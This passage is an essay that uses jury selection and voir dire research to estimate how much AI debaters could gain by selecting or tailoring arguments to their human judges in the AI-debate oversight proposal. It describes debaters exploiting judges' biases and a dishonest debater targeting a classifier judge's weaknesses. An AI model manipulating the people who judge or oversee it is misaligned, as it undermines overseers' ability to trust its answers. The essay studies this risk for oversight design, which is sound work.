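# Jury Selection and Jury Consulting as Evidence on How Much AI Debaters Could Gain by Targeting Their Judges

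## How juries are chosen, and what this has to do with AI debate

Jury selection is the process by which a court chooses the citizens who will decide a trial. In the United States, the lawyers on both sides help question the prospective jurors and may remove some of them, including a limited number without giving a reason. Many trial lawyers believe that they win cases this way. In the early 1970s, social scientists began offering the defence expert help with jury selection in a series of political trials (Bermant and Shapard, *The Voir Dire Examination, Juror Challenges, and Adversary Advocacy*, 1978). This led to a trade of trial consultants, who are paid to help a party choose jurors and test its arguments.

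The practice bears on AI debate, a proposal for overseeing artificial intelligence in which two AI systems argue opposite answers to a question before a judge, usually human, who picks the winner. A debater skilled enough to need this kind of oversight might also be skilled at working out what its judge already believes. Trial lawyers have tried to use the same kind of knowledge about jurors for decades, and researchers can sometimes count those jurors' votes, which gives some evidence of how much a debater could gain.

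### From the summons to the jury box

A federal court picks names at random from lists of local people and keeps them in a database, still called a jury wheel. It summons some of them, and those who turn up form the venire, the group from which the court draws a jury. *The Effect of Jury Selection on Convictions by Race* (Halper and Kashner, 2024) cites estimates that, across the country in 2019, more than 37 million people were summoned, more than 16 million were qualified and available, and fewer than 1.3 million were sworn in, so the largest drop came before lawyers questioned anyone.

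The next step is voir dire, the questioning of prospective jurors by the judge or the lawyers before a trial. In federal court often only the judge asks questions, though the lawyers can propose them. *The Effect of Peremptory Challenges on Jury and Verdict* (Zeisel and Diamond, 1978) describes voir dire in 12 federal criminal trials in Illinois. The judge first told the whole panel about the case and asked a few questions about the alleged offence. Twelve people then sat in the jury box and gave their names, addresses and occupations, and the occupations of the people they lived with. Most judges also asked about earlier jury service and the ages of children, and several asked whether a friend or relative worked in law enforcement or had been the victim of a crime. These answers gave the lawyers little basis for predicting how a juror would vote.

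People can be removed from the panel in two ways. One is the challenge for cause, in which a lawyer claims that someone cannot be impartial, and the judge, if he or she agrees, removes that person. The law does not limit the number of these challenges. In the 12 trials Zeisel and Diamond studied, judges removed 50 people for cause, including 17 in a politician's extortion trial and 8 in a draft evasion trial. Four of the trials had no such removals.

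The other route is the peremptory strike, which lets each side remove a limited number of prospective jurors without giving a reason. The Supreme Court has forbidden strikes based on race since *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), and it later extended the ban to sex. A lawyer who suspects such a strike can object, and the opponent must then offer a neutral explanation, which the judge may accept or reject. Halper and Kashner quote Justice Stephen Breyer's complaint that the explanation need not be persuasive or even plausible, so lawyers still have considerable room to make such strikes.

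In the Illinois trials, the judge refilled the empty seats after each round of strikes, and the lawyers then considered the replacements. Once both sides had accepted someone, neither could strike that person. Elsewhere, lawyers strike names from a list. A federal criminal jury normally has 12 members, and the court may add up to six alternates, according to the U.S. Courts website.

### How many people each side may strike

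In federal criminal trials, the number of peremptory challenges depends on the charge. The criminal allowances below come from Rule 24(b) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, reproduced in *Title 18 USC Appendix VI*, and the civil allowance comes from *§ 1870. Challenges* in the U.S. Code.

| Type of federal case | Government or plaintiff | Defence |
|---|---|---|
| Capital (the government seeks the death penalty) | 20 | 20 |
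| Other felony | 6 | 10 |
| Misdemeanour | 3 | 3 |
| Civil | 3 | 3 |

Defendants tried together in a federal felony case share ten peremptory challenges, unless the judge allows more. In 1976 the Supreme Court proposed cutting the number of challenges in criminal cases and giving both sides the same number in ordinary felony cases, but Congress rejected the proposal the following year. States set their own numbers, and Halper and Kashner give a median of six per side in non-capital felonies.

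According to *Judge Brady*, a page of instructions for lawyers from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Indiana, the judge generally calls 35 to 40 people for a criminal trial and seats 12 jurors and two alternates. The defence gets ten strikes and the government six, plus one more each for the alternates. Filling the 14 seats and using all 18 strikes would take 32 people, so the two sides could remove about half of those called. Lawyers often use fewer strikes than they have. In Zeisel and Diamond's 12 trials, only one side in one case used all its strikes, a misdemeanour defence that had three.

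In *United States v. Paitsel* (2021), a federal court repeated the Supreme Court's view that peremptory strikes are "not of federal constitutional dimension" and exist in federal trials because Rule 24(b) provides them. Legislatures and courts can abolish such strikes, and several have. English lawyers almost never used theirs by the 1970s, and Parliament abolished them for England and Wales in the Criminal Justice Act 1988, with effect from January 1989. Canada abolished them in September 2019. In August 2021, Arizona's Supreme Court abolished them for all state-court trials in which jury selection began after 1 January 2022. Arizona was the first American state to do so, and the change let researchers compare the periods before and after it.

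### The first ballot

Lawyers use strikes before the jury hears the case, so whether strikes can affect the verdict depends on what happens between the jurors' first impressions and their final decision. The best-known evidence on this comes from *The American Jury* (1966), by Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel. They interviewed jurors from 225 criminal trials in Chicago and Brooklyn, reconstructed the first ballot (the jurors' votes at the start of deliberation), and compared it with the verdict. The table gives the results as Zeisel and Diamond reprint them.

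| Guilty votes on first ballot | Share of trials | Jury convicted | Jury acquitted | Jury hung |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 1 to 5 | 18% | 2% | 91% | 7% |
| 6 | 4% | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 7 to 11 | 47% | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| 12 | 19% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

In nearly a third of the trials, the jurors agreed from the start. In most of the others, the jury reached the verdict that the first majority favored. Kalven and Zeisel compared deliberation to developing a film, which brings out a picture that the exposure has already fixed.

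Some of these percentages are based on few cases. The row for an even split covers about nine trials, and the 2% in the row above it represents a single conviction. Jurors also reported their votes from memory afterwards, and they may well have changed each other's minds before the first vote.

A bigger problem for jury selection is that strong evidence produces both a lopsided first ballot and a matching verdict. *A Jury of One*, an analysis of answers from about 3,500 jurors in four large urban courts, found that first votes closely followed the strength of the evidence. So the table cannot show what would have happened if a different juror had heard the same evidence. It shows that early majorities usually win, which is necessary for strikes to work but far from sufficient.

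Zeisel and Diamond nevertheless drew a smooth curve through the table, freehand, to estimate the chance of conviction for any first ballot. Taken at face value, the curve implies that going from six guilty votes to five lowers the chance of conviction from 42% to 23%, while going from eleven to ten lowers it only from 97% to 94%. Any advantage lawyers gain from choosing jurors should therefore come mostly in close cases.

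### AI debate and its judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a weakness in training AI systems on human approval. People can reward a good answer only if they can recognise one, and on hard questions they may not be able to. The paper proposes a game in which two AI agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human reads the exchange and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each to win as often as it can.

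AI debate depends on lies being harder to defend than to expose. Suppose two agents are debating where someone should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge only has to check this last claim rather than compare every possible destination.

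Irving and colleagues give this a mathematical form. They write the judge as a function H, which takes the question q and the debaters' statements and returns a verdict. With one statement from each side, the first debater wins if

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if there is some statement x that earns a favourable verdict whatever reply y the opponent makes. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". With enough rounds and perfect play, a judge of modest computing power can settle any problem in the class that computer scientists call PSPACE, which they believe to be far larger than the class the judge could solve unaided.

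This theory treats H as fixed, which does no harm for many questions. If a debate depends on whether an express passport takes two weeks, any competent judge who looks it up will reach the same answer. But judges can disagree on questions of value, such as whether a town should spend its surplus on a clinic or a library, even when they agree on the facts. The debaters can establish what each would cost and how many people would use it, and two judges can accept all of this and still choose differently because they weigh health and learning differently. Changing the judge can therefore change the formula's value even with perfect play on both sides, so the winner depends partly on who is judging.

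Irving and colleagues anticipated some of this. They grant that one can believe in debate for telling a cat from a dog in a hidden photograph and still doubt it for complex moral questions, where judges may refuse to give up a mistaken first sentiment. They also worry about belief bias, the habit of rating an argument by whether one already likes its conclusion. That worry applies to factual claims too. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and deliberately recruited human judges with mainstream and with sceptical beliefs, because earlier work on debate had left prior beliefs out. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own* (2025) reports that the judge's prior beliefs played a significant part in subjective domains, though its judge was a language model. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate,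 but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) came closer to a jury by assigning prior beliefs to simulated judges and having them deliberate together for three rounds.

A courtroom is an imperfect model of AI debate. A lawyer must argue the client's side, whereas debaters in the 2018 proposal choose their answers and may choose the same one. Irving and colleagues still consider legal argument a useful analogy, because in both settings experts explain a matter to people who know little about it and must then decide.

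### Selecting and tailoring

Advocates can use knowledge of their judges to select, which means changing who decides, or to tailor, which means changing what they say to suit whoever decides. A defence lawyer selects by striking a retired police officer from the jury, or tailors by keeping the officer and building the closing argument around careless handling of evidence, because an officer will notice it.

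The 2018 proposal gives the debaters no say in who judges them. One of its suggested cures for belief bias, a majority vote among several randomly chosen judges, would rule out selection entirely. Debaters could still tailor their arguments to the judge, and Irving and colleagues expect the best play to include strategies for influencing the judge's biases. This would help debate if bias is easier to reduce than to inflame, and hurt it otherwise. Because human time is expensive, they also suggest training a model to predict the human judge's decisions, which would make a forecast of the judge part of training from the start.

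Their one experiment happens to show tailoring in a pure form. The judge was an image classifier that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. One debater argued for the true digit and the other for a false one, and each revealed three of the pixels. Both could search through their moves with full access to the judge, so the dishonest debater could target its weaknesses, and the lies that succeeded clustered on 8s and 9s. The honest debater had the same access and won 88.9% of the time. When the classifier was given six random pixels without a debate, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time, but the comparison is loose because it was choosing among ten digits instead of two. The debaters could also reveal only real pixels, and on a question of value the honest side has no evidence that solid.

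Selecting judges matters even though the design excludes it, because it can return through the way the scheme is run. Somebody has to decide who enters the judge pool, the people from whom a debate's judges are drawn. Another remedy that Irving and colleagues suggest is to give more weight to people who judge better, which means somebody has to decide who they are. Selecting is also easier to measure than tailoring, because court rules fix the number of strikes. Both methods require forecasting a person's leaning, the tendency to favour one side before deliberating with others, so evidence on how well lawyers and consultants forecast leanings is relevant to tailoring too.

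### What fixes the gain from selecting

The gain depends on four quantities, and the first is how much the judges differ. If everyone in the pool would decide the case the same way, it makes no difference who is left. Let σ be the standard deviation of leanings in the pool.

Next is how well a side can predict those differences. The measure is the predictive correlation r, the correlation between the side's forecasts and people's true leanings, which runs from 0 for a useless forecast to 1 for a perfect one. The number of people the side can remove comes third. It determines how far the average forecast for those who remain lies from the average for the whole pool; call that distance i, again in standard deviations. If forecasts and leanings are related along a straight line, the average leaning of the remaining people moves by

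gain = r × i × σ.

Because the three factors are multiplied together, even a large number of strikes gains nothing if the forecast is useless. Weak forecasts, however, are more useful than they are commonly taken to be. Researchers often report variance explained, the share of the differences between people's verdicts that a set of predictors accounts for, which is the square of r. A forecast that explains only 9% of the variance therefore has an r of 0.3, and it delivers 30% of what a perfect forecast would gain from the same strikes.

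The fourth quantity is how much of one side's gain the opponent cancels. If both sides predict jurors' leanings equally well and have the same number of strikes, they shift the jury's average leaning by equal amounts in opposite directions, leaving a jury with fewer people at either extreme. Courts rely on this. Bermant and Shapard point out that lawyers openly seek a favourable jury and leave impartiality to the contest between the two sides, and call this assumption part of "the adversary myth". The gains don't fully cancel when one side is better at choosing jurors. In a survey of trial judges from Kalven and Zeisel's project, the judges rated the opposing lawyers as evenly matched in 76% of 3,576 criminal cases and mismatched in the rest.

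Two AI debaters would be easier to match in skill than two opposing lawyers, since the same network can play both parts. Equal skill keeps the choice of judges from skewing the outcome only if each debater can respond to the other's choices. If an operator picks the judge pool before the debate begins, no opponent can strike judges from it.

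## How much verdicts depend on who is judging

The less jurors differ, the less a lawyer can gain by choosing among them, so we first need to know how often a verdict would change if different people heard the same case.

Kalven and Zeisel asked the judges in about 3,500 jury trials what verdict they would have given themselves. Judge and jury agreed in 78% of the trials, according to *Jury Decision Making* (Devine, Clayton and colleagues, 2001), a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries. The jury was more lenient in 19% and more severe in 3%, so having the judge decide instead would have changed the outcome in about one trial in five.

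That figure probably overstates what a lawyer could achieve, because a lawyer can only replace some lay people with others. Judges sometimes know things the jury never heard, such as a defendant's criminal record, and years on the bench may make them less willing to believe a defendant.

### Why researchers study the pool

Comparing the verdicts of different juries can mislead us about which jurors convict more, because lawyers choose jurors with the case in mind. If prosecutors struck young people most heavily when their evidence was weak, the weakest cases would go to the oldest juries. Many of those juries would acquit, so older people would look lenient even if they were the jurors most inclined to convict.

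Random selection avoids this problem at an earlier stage, when the panels are formed. In the two Florida counties that supplied the data for the best-known studies, a computer program picks names from the list of licensed drivers and assigns those who turn up to panels. The program has no information about defendants or charges, so a defendant faces an unusually old panel only by chance. Over several hundred trials, the cases with old panels should be about as strong as the cases with young ones, so if old panels still lead to convictions more often, the strength of the evidence cannot be the reason.

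Researchers can check whether the assignment was random. *Unequal Jury Representation and Its Consequences* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2021) tested whether 14 characteristics of the defendant and the case predicted who was in the jury pool in Texas trials. Of the 168 relationships estimated, 5 were statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the roughly 8 expected by chance.

The method measures the effect of the people who came to court, but the lawyers then strike some of them. If strikes remove the people at both extremes, juries will differ less than pools do, and the pool's measured effect on verdicts will be smaller than it would be if nobody could strike anyone.

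### Age, race, neighbourhood and politics

The clearest numbers on verdicts concern age. *The Role of Age in Jury Selection and Trial Outcomes* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2012) covers more than 700 felony trials held in Lake and Sarasota Counties, Florida, between 2000 and 2010. Juries there have six members and must be unanimous. They convicted 79% of the time when the average age of the jury pool was above 50, as it was in about half of the trials, and 68% of the time when it was below 50.

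With about 350 trials in each group, sampling error means the true gap could be anywhere from about 5 to 17 percentage points. The economists also estimated the effect of the seated jury's age, using only the variation predicted by the pool's age so that the lawyers' choices could not distort the result. They estimated that a jury with an average age above 50 was 15 percentage points more likely to convict than a younger one.

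Taken at face value, a gap of 11 points means that at least 11 trials in every 100 would have ended differently if a younger pool had replaced an older one. The true number could be higher, because changes in opposite directions cancel out in an average. The Florida data show some sign of this, since older pools were harsher on men, who made up most of the defendants, but more lenient towards women.

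Age may be a proxy for conservatism. Anwar and colleagues found in the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, that support for the death penalty and for harsher courts rises with age, especially between 20 and 40. Conviction rates also rose most steeply with age among the younger jury pools. It matters little to a lawyer whether age or conservatism produces the convictions, since striking an older person removes both.

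The same economists had already used the Florida trials to study race, in *The Impact of Jury Race in Criminal Trials* (2012). Juries from all-white pools convicted Black defendants 16 percentage points more often than white defendants. When the pool contained at least one Black person, the gap disappeared. The effect is surprisingly large, since one person in the pool might never reach a six-member jury. Part of it may be indirect, because a prosecutor who uses a strike on that person has one fewer for others. Bayer, quoted in Queen Mary University of London's *All-white juries in parts of the US convict black defendants more* (2012), attributed the difference to "the luck of the draw".

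The Texas study had a different setting and a different outcome. It covered Harris County, which includes Houston, where the court randomly assigns about 65 people to each trial. The county keeps no record of jurors' race, so Anwar and colleagues used their zip codes instead. Some neighbourhoods supplied far more than their share of the jury pool and others far less. In the over-represented zip codes, on average, 65% of residents were white and the median family income was about $77,000, compared with 26% and $38,000 in the under-represented ones.

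The main analysis used 734 trials from 2005 to 2012 in which the defendant could receive a life sentence and had chosen to let the jury set the sentence. For Black defendants, raising the share of the jury pool from the most over-represented neighbourhoods by ten percentage points increased the average sentence by about nine years, counting an acquittal as zero years, and the chance of a life sentence by about nine percentage points. The study found no significant effect for white or Hispanic defendants, but it included only 104 white and 194 Hispanic defendants, compared with 436 Black defendants.

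Anwar and colleagues then estimated that if pools matched the county's population, the average sentence of Black defendants would fall from 37 years to about 22, and their chance of a life sentence from about 11% to 2%. They regard these reductions as an upper bound because they used neighbourhood populations from the 2000 census, and some neighbourhoods had grown quickly since.

The simulation's estimate also calls for caution because it assumes that the pattern continues well outside the range the trials cover. If a court draws 65 people at random, the share who come from any given quarter of the pool will be within about five points of 25% in roughly two trials out of three. The simulation cuts the share from the most over-represented neighbourhoods from 25% to 12%, and raises the share from the most under-represented ones from 25% to 46%. Chance would rarely have produced the first change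 and almost never the second.

Most of the Texas effect is also probably about punishment rather than guilt. Juries convicted in about 91% of the trials that the researchers could match to a panel, which leaves few acquittals for a different pool to add to or remove. A Texas jury can sometimes choose any sentence from five to 99 years, and the law gives little guidance on choosing between 20 and 40. Two jurors who agree about what the defendant did can still differ by decades. Judges of a debate over a question of value can likewise agree on the facts and reach different verdicts, so the sentencing result may be a better guide to those debates than the Florida convictions.

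In Sweden, researchers can study how the people deciding a case affect the verdict without inferring it from the jury pool. Political parties there appoint lay judges, who decide criminal cases together with a professional judge, and the court assigns them to cases at random. *Politics in the Courtroom* (Anwar, Bayer and Hjalmarsson, 2019) used this random assignment to study the effect of party. It covered more than 950 cases of crimes against the person decided by the Gothenburg District Court between 2009 and 2012, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Lay judges political affiliations affect verdicts in Swedish criminal cases*. Convictions of young defendants, and of defendants with distinctly Arabic-sounding names, rose substantially when the court assigned lay judges from the far-right Sweden Democrats. Hjalmarsson adds that lay judges influence the votes of their closest peers,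 so one appointment can change more than one vote.

Each of these studies examines one trait that a court happens to record. Two panels with the same average age can still differ in their trust of the police or their experience of crime, and a skilled questioner might discover those differences. The pool studies therefore give a minimum estimate of how much the choice of jurors matters.

### What the evidence decides

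Most jury research gives a different impression. Devine and colleagues list several factors that consistently affect verdicts, including the strength of the evidence, the mix of attitudes on the jury, and how closely jurors resemble the defendant. More than half of the 206 studies they reviewed examined the characteristics of the people involved, but reviews of the field have found little sign that demographic traits, such as sex or occupation, consistently predict verdicts in criminal trials.

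Christy Visher's *Juror Decision Making* (1987) supports this view with interviews of jurors from sexual assault trials. The evidence dominated their decisions, particularly physical evidence and evidence that the attacker had used force, while the characteristics of the victim and the defendant mattered much less.

These findings are compatible with the pool studies, partly because a trait can push verdicts in different directions in different trials. Older pools were harsher on men and more lenient towards women, so a researcher who studied a more even mix of men and women might conclude that age had no effect. A lawyer only needs to know how older people will react to the defendant in this trial, not whether age has a consistent effect across all trials.

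The other reason is that a factor explains more of the differences between verdicts when it varies more from trial to trial. Evidence varies enormously. One defendant has confessed on video, and another was picked out by a single witness at night. Juries vary much less, because each is a group drawn from the same county. If individual leanings have a standard deviation of σ, the average leaning of 12 randomly chosen people has a standard deviation of σ/√12, or about 0.29σ. Evidence would therefore explain most of the differences between verdicts even if each juror's leaning strongly affected their own vote.

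In Texas, the make-up of the jury pool explained only 2.6% of the variation in sentence length among Black defendants who could receive a life sentence. That small share is misleading, because the same estimates imply that drawing ten percentage points more of the pool from one group of neighbourhoods changes the sentence by nine years. The share is small because random panels of 65 people are so alike that the differences between them can explain little of the variation in sentences.

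In the basic form of AI debate, one person decides, and that person's leaning varies by the full σ, about three and a half times as much as the average leaning of a 12-person jury. So if judges' leanings vary as much as jurors' do, who judges a debate should matter more than who sits on a jury. Using several judges and a majority vote would reduce this difference.

### The liberation hypothesis

Kalven and Zeisel had an explanation for how evidence could dominate while personal views still counted. They found that many of the trials in which judge and jury disagreed involved close evidence. Their idea, now known as the liberation hypothesis, is that doubt about the evidence frees jurors to follow their sentiments. A juror who feels sorry for a defendant will still convict if the evidence is overwhelming, but will resolve the doubt in the defendant's favour if the evidence could go either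 way, and may sincerely believe he or she is only weighing the facts.

The hypothesis predicts that facts with no legal bearing on guilt should affect verdicts mainly where the evidence is weak or mixed. Visher and Barbara Reskin tested this in *The Impacts of Evidence and Extralegal Factors in Jurors' Decisions* (1986), using jurors from 38 sexual assault trials in Indianapolis. They found that such facts did influence jurors, but largely in trials where the prosecution had little hard evidence. This fits the hypothesis, although the study covered only 38 trials for one type of crime and relied on what jurors said afterwards.

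If the hypothesis is right, the average effects from Florida understate how much jurors' identity affects verdicts in close trials, because the average includes trials that any jury would have decided the same way. In Kalven and Zeisel's table of first ballots, the jurors agreed from the start in 31% of trials. If the pool's age made no difference in a similar share of the Florida trials, the 11-point gap would come entirely from the other 69%, where it would be about 16 points. If the pool's age could affect the verdict in only a third of trials, the gap in those trials would be 33 points. These figures are illustrations, since nobody has sorted the Florida trials by the strength of the evidence.

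A judge who is still unsure after hearing both sides of an AI debate is in much the same position as a juror in a close trial. The debate could make the answer clear, and the judge's leaning would then matter less, but when it doesn't, the effects in close trials are the more relevant comparison.

### Removing opponents of the death penalty

In death penalty trials, courts screen jurors for one strong attitude. The same jury usually decides first whether the defendant is guilty and then, if so, whether to impose death. Before the trial starts, the judge removes for cause anyone who would never vote for a death sentence, a process lawyers call death qualification. Because these removals are for cause, they don't use up any of the prosecution's peremptory strikes.

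In *Witherspoon v. Illinois* (1968), the Supreme Court ruled that a state could not carry out a death sentence if the trial court had excluded prospective jurors merely for having general objections to the penalty. In *Wainwright v. Witt* (1985), it allowed judges to exclude anyone whose views on the death penalty would prevent or substantially impair the performance of a juror's duties. Neither test concerns guilt, but people who oppose the death penalty also tend to worry more about convicting the innocent and to trust prosecutors less, so removing them could make a jury more likely to convict.

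In *The Effects of Death Qualification on Jurors' Predisposition to Convict and on the Quality of Deliberation* (1984), Claudia Cowan, William Thompson and Phoebe Ellsworth showed 288 adults a two-and-a-half-hour video of a simulated murder trial and asked for a verdict. Of the 258 people who could have served in a capital trial, 78% voted to convict on some charge, compared with 53% of the 30 whom a court would have excluded for their opposition to the death penalty. The participants then deliberated for an hour in groups of 12, and the difference persisted. People in groups that included opponents of the death penalty also remembered the evidence better than people in groups without any.

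The 25-point gap between the two kinds of juror is large, even allowing for the small number of excluded people, but the effect on the jury as a whole is much smaller. Among all 288 participants, 75% voted to convict, so removing the 30 opponents of the death penalty raised the rate by less than three points. On a jury of 12, that is about a third of a vote on the first ballot, which could still matter in a close case because the first majority usually prevails. Selecting on a strong attitude gains little when few people hold it. It would gain more in a county where a third of the venire opposed the death penalty.

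The Supreme Court considered this research in *Lockhart v. McCree* (1986). Ardia McCree was on trial in Arkansas for a murder committed during a robbery, and the judge removed eight prospective jurors who said they could never vote for death. The jury convicted McCree but sentenced him to life without parole. He argued that the removals had denied him an impartial jury on the question of guilt, and two lower federal courts agreed with him.

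The Supreme Court reversed their decision. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for the Court, criticised the studies, partly because the newer experiments did not use sworn jurors in real trials and could not show that including opponents of the death penalty would have changed a verdict. He then assumed for the sake of argument that the studies were sound and that death qualification produced juries somewhat more prone to convict. The Court held that this did not violate the Constitution. The requirement of a fair cross-section of the community applied to the pool of potential jurors rather than to the 12 people finally chosen, and people who shared an opinion about the death penalty were not a distinctive group for the purposes of that requirement.

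The Court judged impartiality juror by juror. McCree accepted that each person on his jury could follow the law. The same 12 people could have been seated by chance, and the Court could not see how they would be impartial then but biased in his case. The Court treated the luck of the draw as harmless, although the later Florida studies found that it changes verdicts. It also overlooked the difference between luck, which favours each side about equally over many trials, and a rule that always removes the same kind of person. Justice Thurgood Marshall made a similar objection in dissent, writing that prosecutors could now obtain a jury especially likely to convict simply by announcing that they would seek the death penalty.

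## What questioning jurors reveals

The people in a venire differ enough to change verdicts, but lawyers can only exploit the differences they know about. They learn most of these from voir dire, which is a crude measure of jurors' leanings. Prospective jurors answer questions about their lives and opinions, usually in public and in a hurry, and the lawyers try to predict their votes from the answers. The questions may be irrelevant to the case, jurors may hide their biases or not recognise them, and lawyers can misread honest answers. Each of these problems lowers the predictive correlation r, and therefore the gain from strikes.

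### Who asks the questions

Practice varies between courtrooms because judges largely decide who may ask questions and for how long. In *Voir Dire Practices in U.S. Courts*, Hannaford-Agor and Moffett (2023) analysed 5,681 reports by judges and lawyers on their most recent jury trial. The table gives the shares of trials in state and federal courts. The last five rows add up to more than 100% because courts combine methods.

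| | State courts | Federal courts |
|---|---|---|
| Judge asks all or most of the questions | 21% | 63% |
| Judge and lawyers share them equally | 30% | 20% |
| Lawyers ask all or most of them | 49% | 17% |
| Questions to the whole venire | 75% | 84% |
| Questions to individuals in the jury box | 52% | 56% |
| Questions to individuals at sidebar, out of others' hearing | 36% | 24% |
| Standard written questionnaire | 12% | 9% |
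| Questionnaire written for the case | 2% | 3% |

In the most common format, the judge or a lawyer asks the whole room a question, and anyone it applies to raises a hand. People who would rather not answer can avoid it by not raising their hands.

Questionnaires written for the case are rare, although judges and lawyers who had used them rated their helpfulness 6.8 out of 7 on average. The share of state trials using standard questionnaires fell from 34% in 2007 to 12% in 2023. One reason for courts to limit questioning is the time it takes. Jury selection takes a median of two hours, and about four when the court uses a questionnaire written for the case. In the 2007 survey, it took 105 minutes longer when lawyers asked all the questions, and 47 minutes less when the judge did, than when they split the questions equally.

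The judges and lawyers who answered the 2023 survey were mostly content with the process. On a seven-point scale, lawyers rated voir dire about 5.5 on average as a guide to using their strikes, and judges rated it 6.2. Neither group sees how the people they removed would have voted, so they have little chance to learn from experience when they were wrong.

### "Can you be fair?"

In *Asking about bias*, Clayman and Fox (2025) studied transcripts of questioning in five trials, four criminal and one civil. The exchanges tended to follow the same pattern. The judge or a lawyer mentioned something that might bias a juror, such as knowing one of the parties, and asked for a show of hands. A juror who raised a hand explained the circumstances. The judge or lawyer then asked whether that juror could still be fair.

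The 107 questions of this last kind were hard to word neutrally. Jurors can easily and respectably say yes to "You could be fair and impartial?", but saying yes when asked whether they would be biased is embarrassing. Court officials mostly asked about bias anyway, and softened the question by referring to bias indirectly, spreading the responsibility for it, or suggesting that it was slight or unlikely. This may make bias easier to admit, though a juror who hears that any bias is probably slight also learns which answer the court expects. One man in these transcripts admitted sympathy for the defendant only after a pause and several qualifications, but when asked next whether he could set it aside, he promised to without hesitation.

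*Juror, Judge, and Counsel Perceptions of Voir Dire* (Marshall, 1983) compares voir dire with a job interview, which explains some of the pressure on prospective jurors. An applicant can turn a job down, but Marshall points out that the only sure way for a prospective juror to get out of a trial is to declare in public that he or she is too prejudiced to judge it.

Even a juror who wants to answer honestly may be unable to. Lawyers sometimes call "Can you be fair and impartial?" the magic question, because a challenge for cause will probably fail once the juror has said yes. Robertson, Yokum and Palmer (2019), in *The Inability of Jurors to Self-Diagnose Bias*, set out what a juror would need to answer the question correctly. If she has read a newspaper story about the defendant, she must notice that it has affected her, want to correct for it, know the size and direction of the effect, and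 be able to adjust by that amount. To answer, she has to predict whether she will do all of this before she has heard any evidence.

Robertson and his colleagues tested such predictions by creating a bias themselves. Half of their mock jurors read an irrelevant article, and the other half read one that portrayed the defendant very negatively, using facts that a court would not admit as evidence. Everyone then answered questions about their impartiality, taken from the Supreme Court's guidance, and watched a 32-minute video of a medical malpractice trial. The hostile article led to more verdicts against the defendant and higher damages. If people could diagnose their own bias, the jurors who read the hostile article should have admitted bias more often, and removing everyone who admitted bias should have brought the two groups' verdicts closer together.

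The vast majority in both groups said they could be impartial, and people were as likely to admit bias after reading the irrelevant article as after reading the hostile one. Those who admitted bias were no more likely than the others to find the defendant liable. Even after the researchers removed them from the data, the hostile article dramatically raised the damages awarded.

The researchers also asked whether *other* jurors who had read the same article could be fair. People readily said that others would be biased but insisted that they themselves would not be. They said this even after reading the irrelevant article, so the question would remove too many people, and the researchers could not show that it picked out the right ones. The experiments tested only one source of bias, though, and someone who has sued a surgeon may be more aware of his distrust of surgeons than a newspaper reader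 is of the effect of one article.

### What jurors leave out

Jurors can withhold information even on questions of fact, which ought to be easier. A juror knows whether a burglar has broken into her house, and an interviewer can ask her again after the trial. In 1965 the legal scholar Dale Broeder published a study based on interviews with 225 jurors. According to The Jury Expert, a journal for trial consultants, the study found that many of them had withheld information when lawyers questioned them as a group.

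Seltzer, Venuti and Lopes (1991), in *Juror Honesty During the Voir Dire*, recorded the voir dire questions in 31 criminal trials in Washington, D.C., and later asked 190 of the jurors many of them again. About 25% of the jurors said in the interview that they or a relative had been the victim of a crime, but had not said so when asked in court. Almost 30% had failed to mention that they knew a police officer.

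These figures probably overstate how often people in the whole venire keep quiet. Seltzer and colleagues interviewed people who had served on the jury, after lawyers had had the chance to remove those who spoke up. If a venire of 100 people includes 40 crime victims, 20 of whom say so, and the defence strikes those 20, the share of people who concealed something rises from 20% of the venire to 25% of the 80 who remain. The interviews also took place one to three years after the questioning, so some jurors may have become victims, or met a police officer, in the meantime.

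The same arithmetic is a problem for lawyers. Strikes remove jurors who disclose an experience the lawyer wants to avoid, but leave those who had it and said nothing. The jury can therefore include more people with that experience than the answers in court suggest.

Opinions are harder to check than facts, and jurors seem to be less truthful about them. Marshall sent questionnaires to former jurors in two Illinois counties, and 277 replied. About 18% had withheld something in voir dire, on purpose or by accident, and they reported being more truthful about facts than about beliefs. In general, they said they would be more willing to slant their answers to get off a jury than to get on one. But when they described their most recent voir dire, they reported more slanting to get on the jury. A lawyer therefore can't assume that a juror who slants an answer is trying to avoid serving.

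Federal courts mostly leave the questioning of jurors to judges, so it matters for policy whether people are more candid with a judge or with a lawyer. Jones (1987), in *Judge- Versus Attorney-Conducted Voir Dire*, asked 116 randomly selected citizens to rate 29 statements about legal issues in writing on a ten-point scale. An actor posing as a judge or a lawyer then questioned them, and Jones compared their spoken answers with their written ones. People changed their answers almost twice as much for the judge as for the lawyer. A warmer manner from the judge did not make them more candid. Jones suggested that people feel pressure to conform to what they think a judge expects.

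Marshall's survey supports this less clearly. Her former jurors reported different levels of honesty with judges and with lawyers, but the differences followed no consistent pattern, and she drew no conclusion about which questioner was better. Jones's method is more convincing here because Marshall relied on people's own accounts of their honesty, and someone who shifts towards the judge's view without noticing will not report it. Jones measured the shift directly, though in a simulation rather than a courtroom.

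Her design also assumes the written answers are the true ones, which is reasonable but not certain. The assumption fits the opinion of Hannaford-Agor and Moffett that jurors are often more likely to disclose things in writing than in open court or even at sidebar. If they are right, courts rarely use the format in which jurors are most candid.

### Short and long questioning

Candid answers are useful only if the questions bear on the verdict. *The Impact of Minimal Versus Extended Voir Dire and Judicial Rehabilitation* (Salerno, Campbell and colleagues, 2021) reports three experiments that tested this with 2,041 people recruited online. Each experiment used a different civil case: an insurer's alleged bad-faith refusal of a claim, a suit for wrongful birth, and a doctor's missed diagnosis. The researchers randomly assigned people to answer no questions, a minimal set or an extended set before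 they read the case and gave a verdict.

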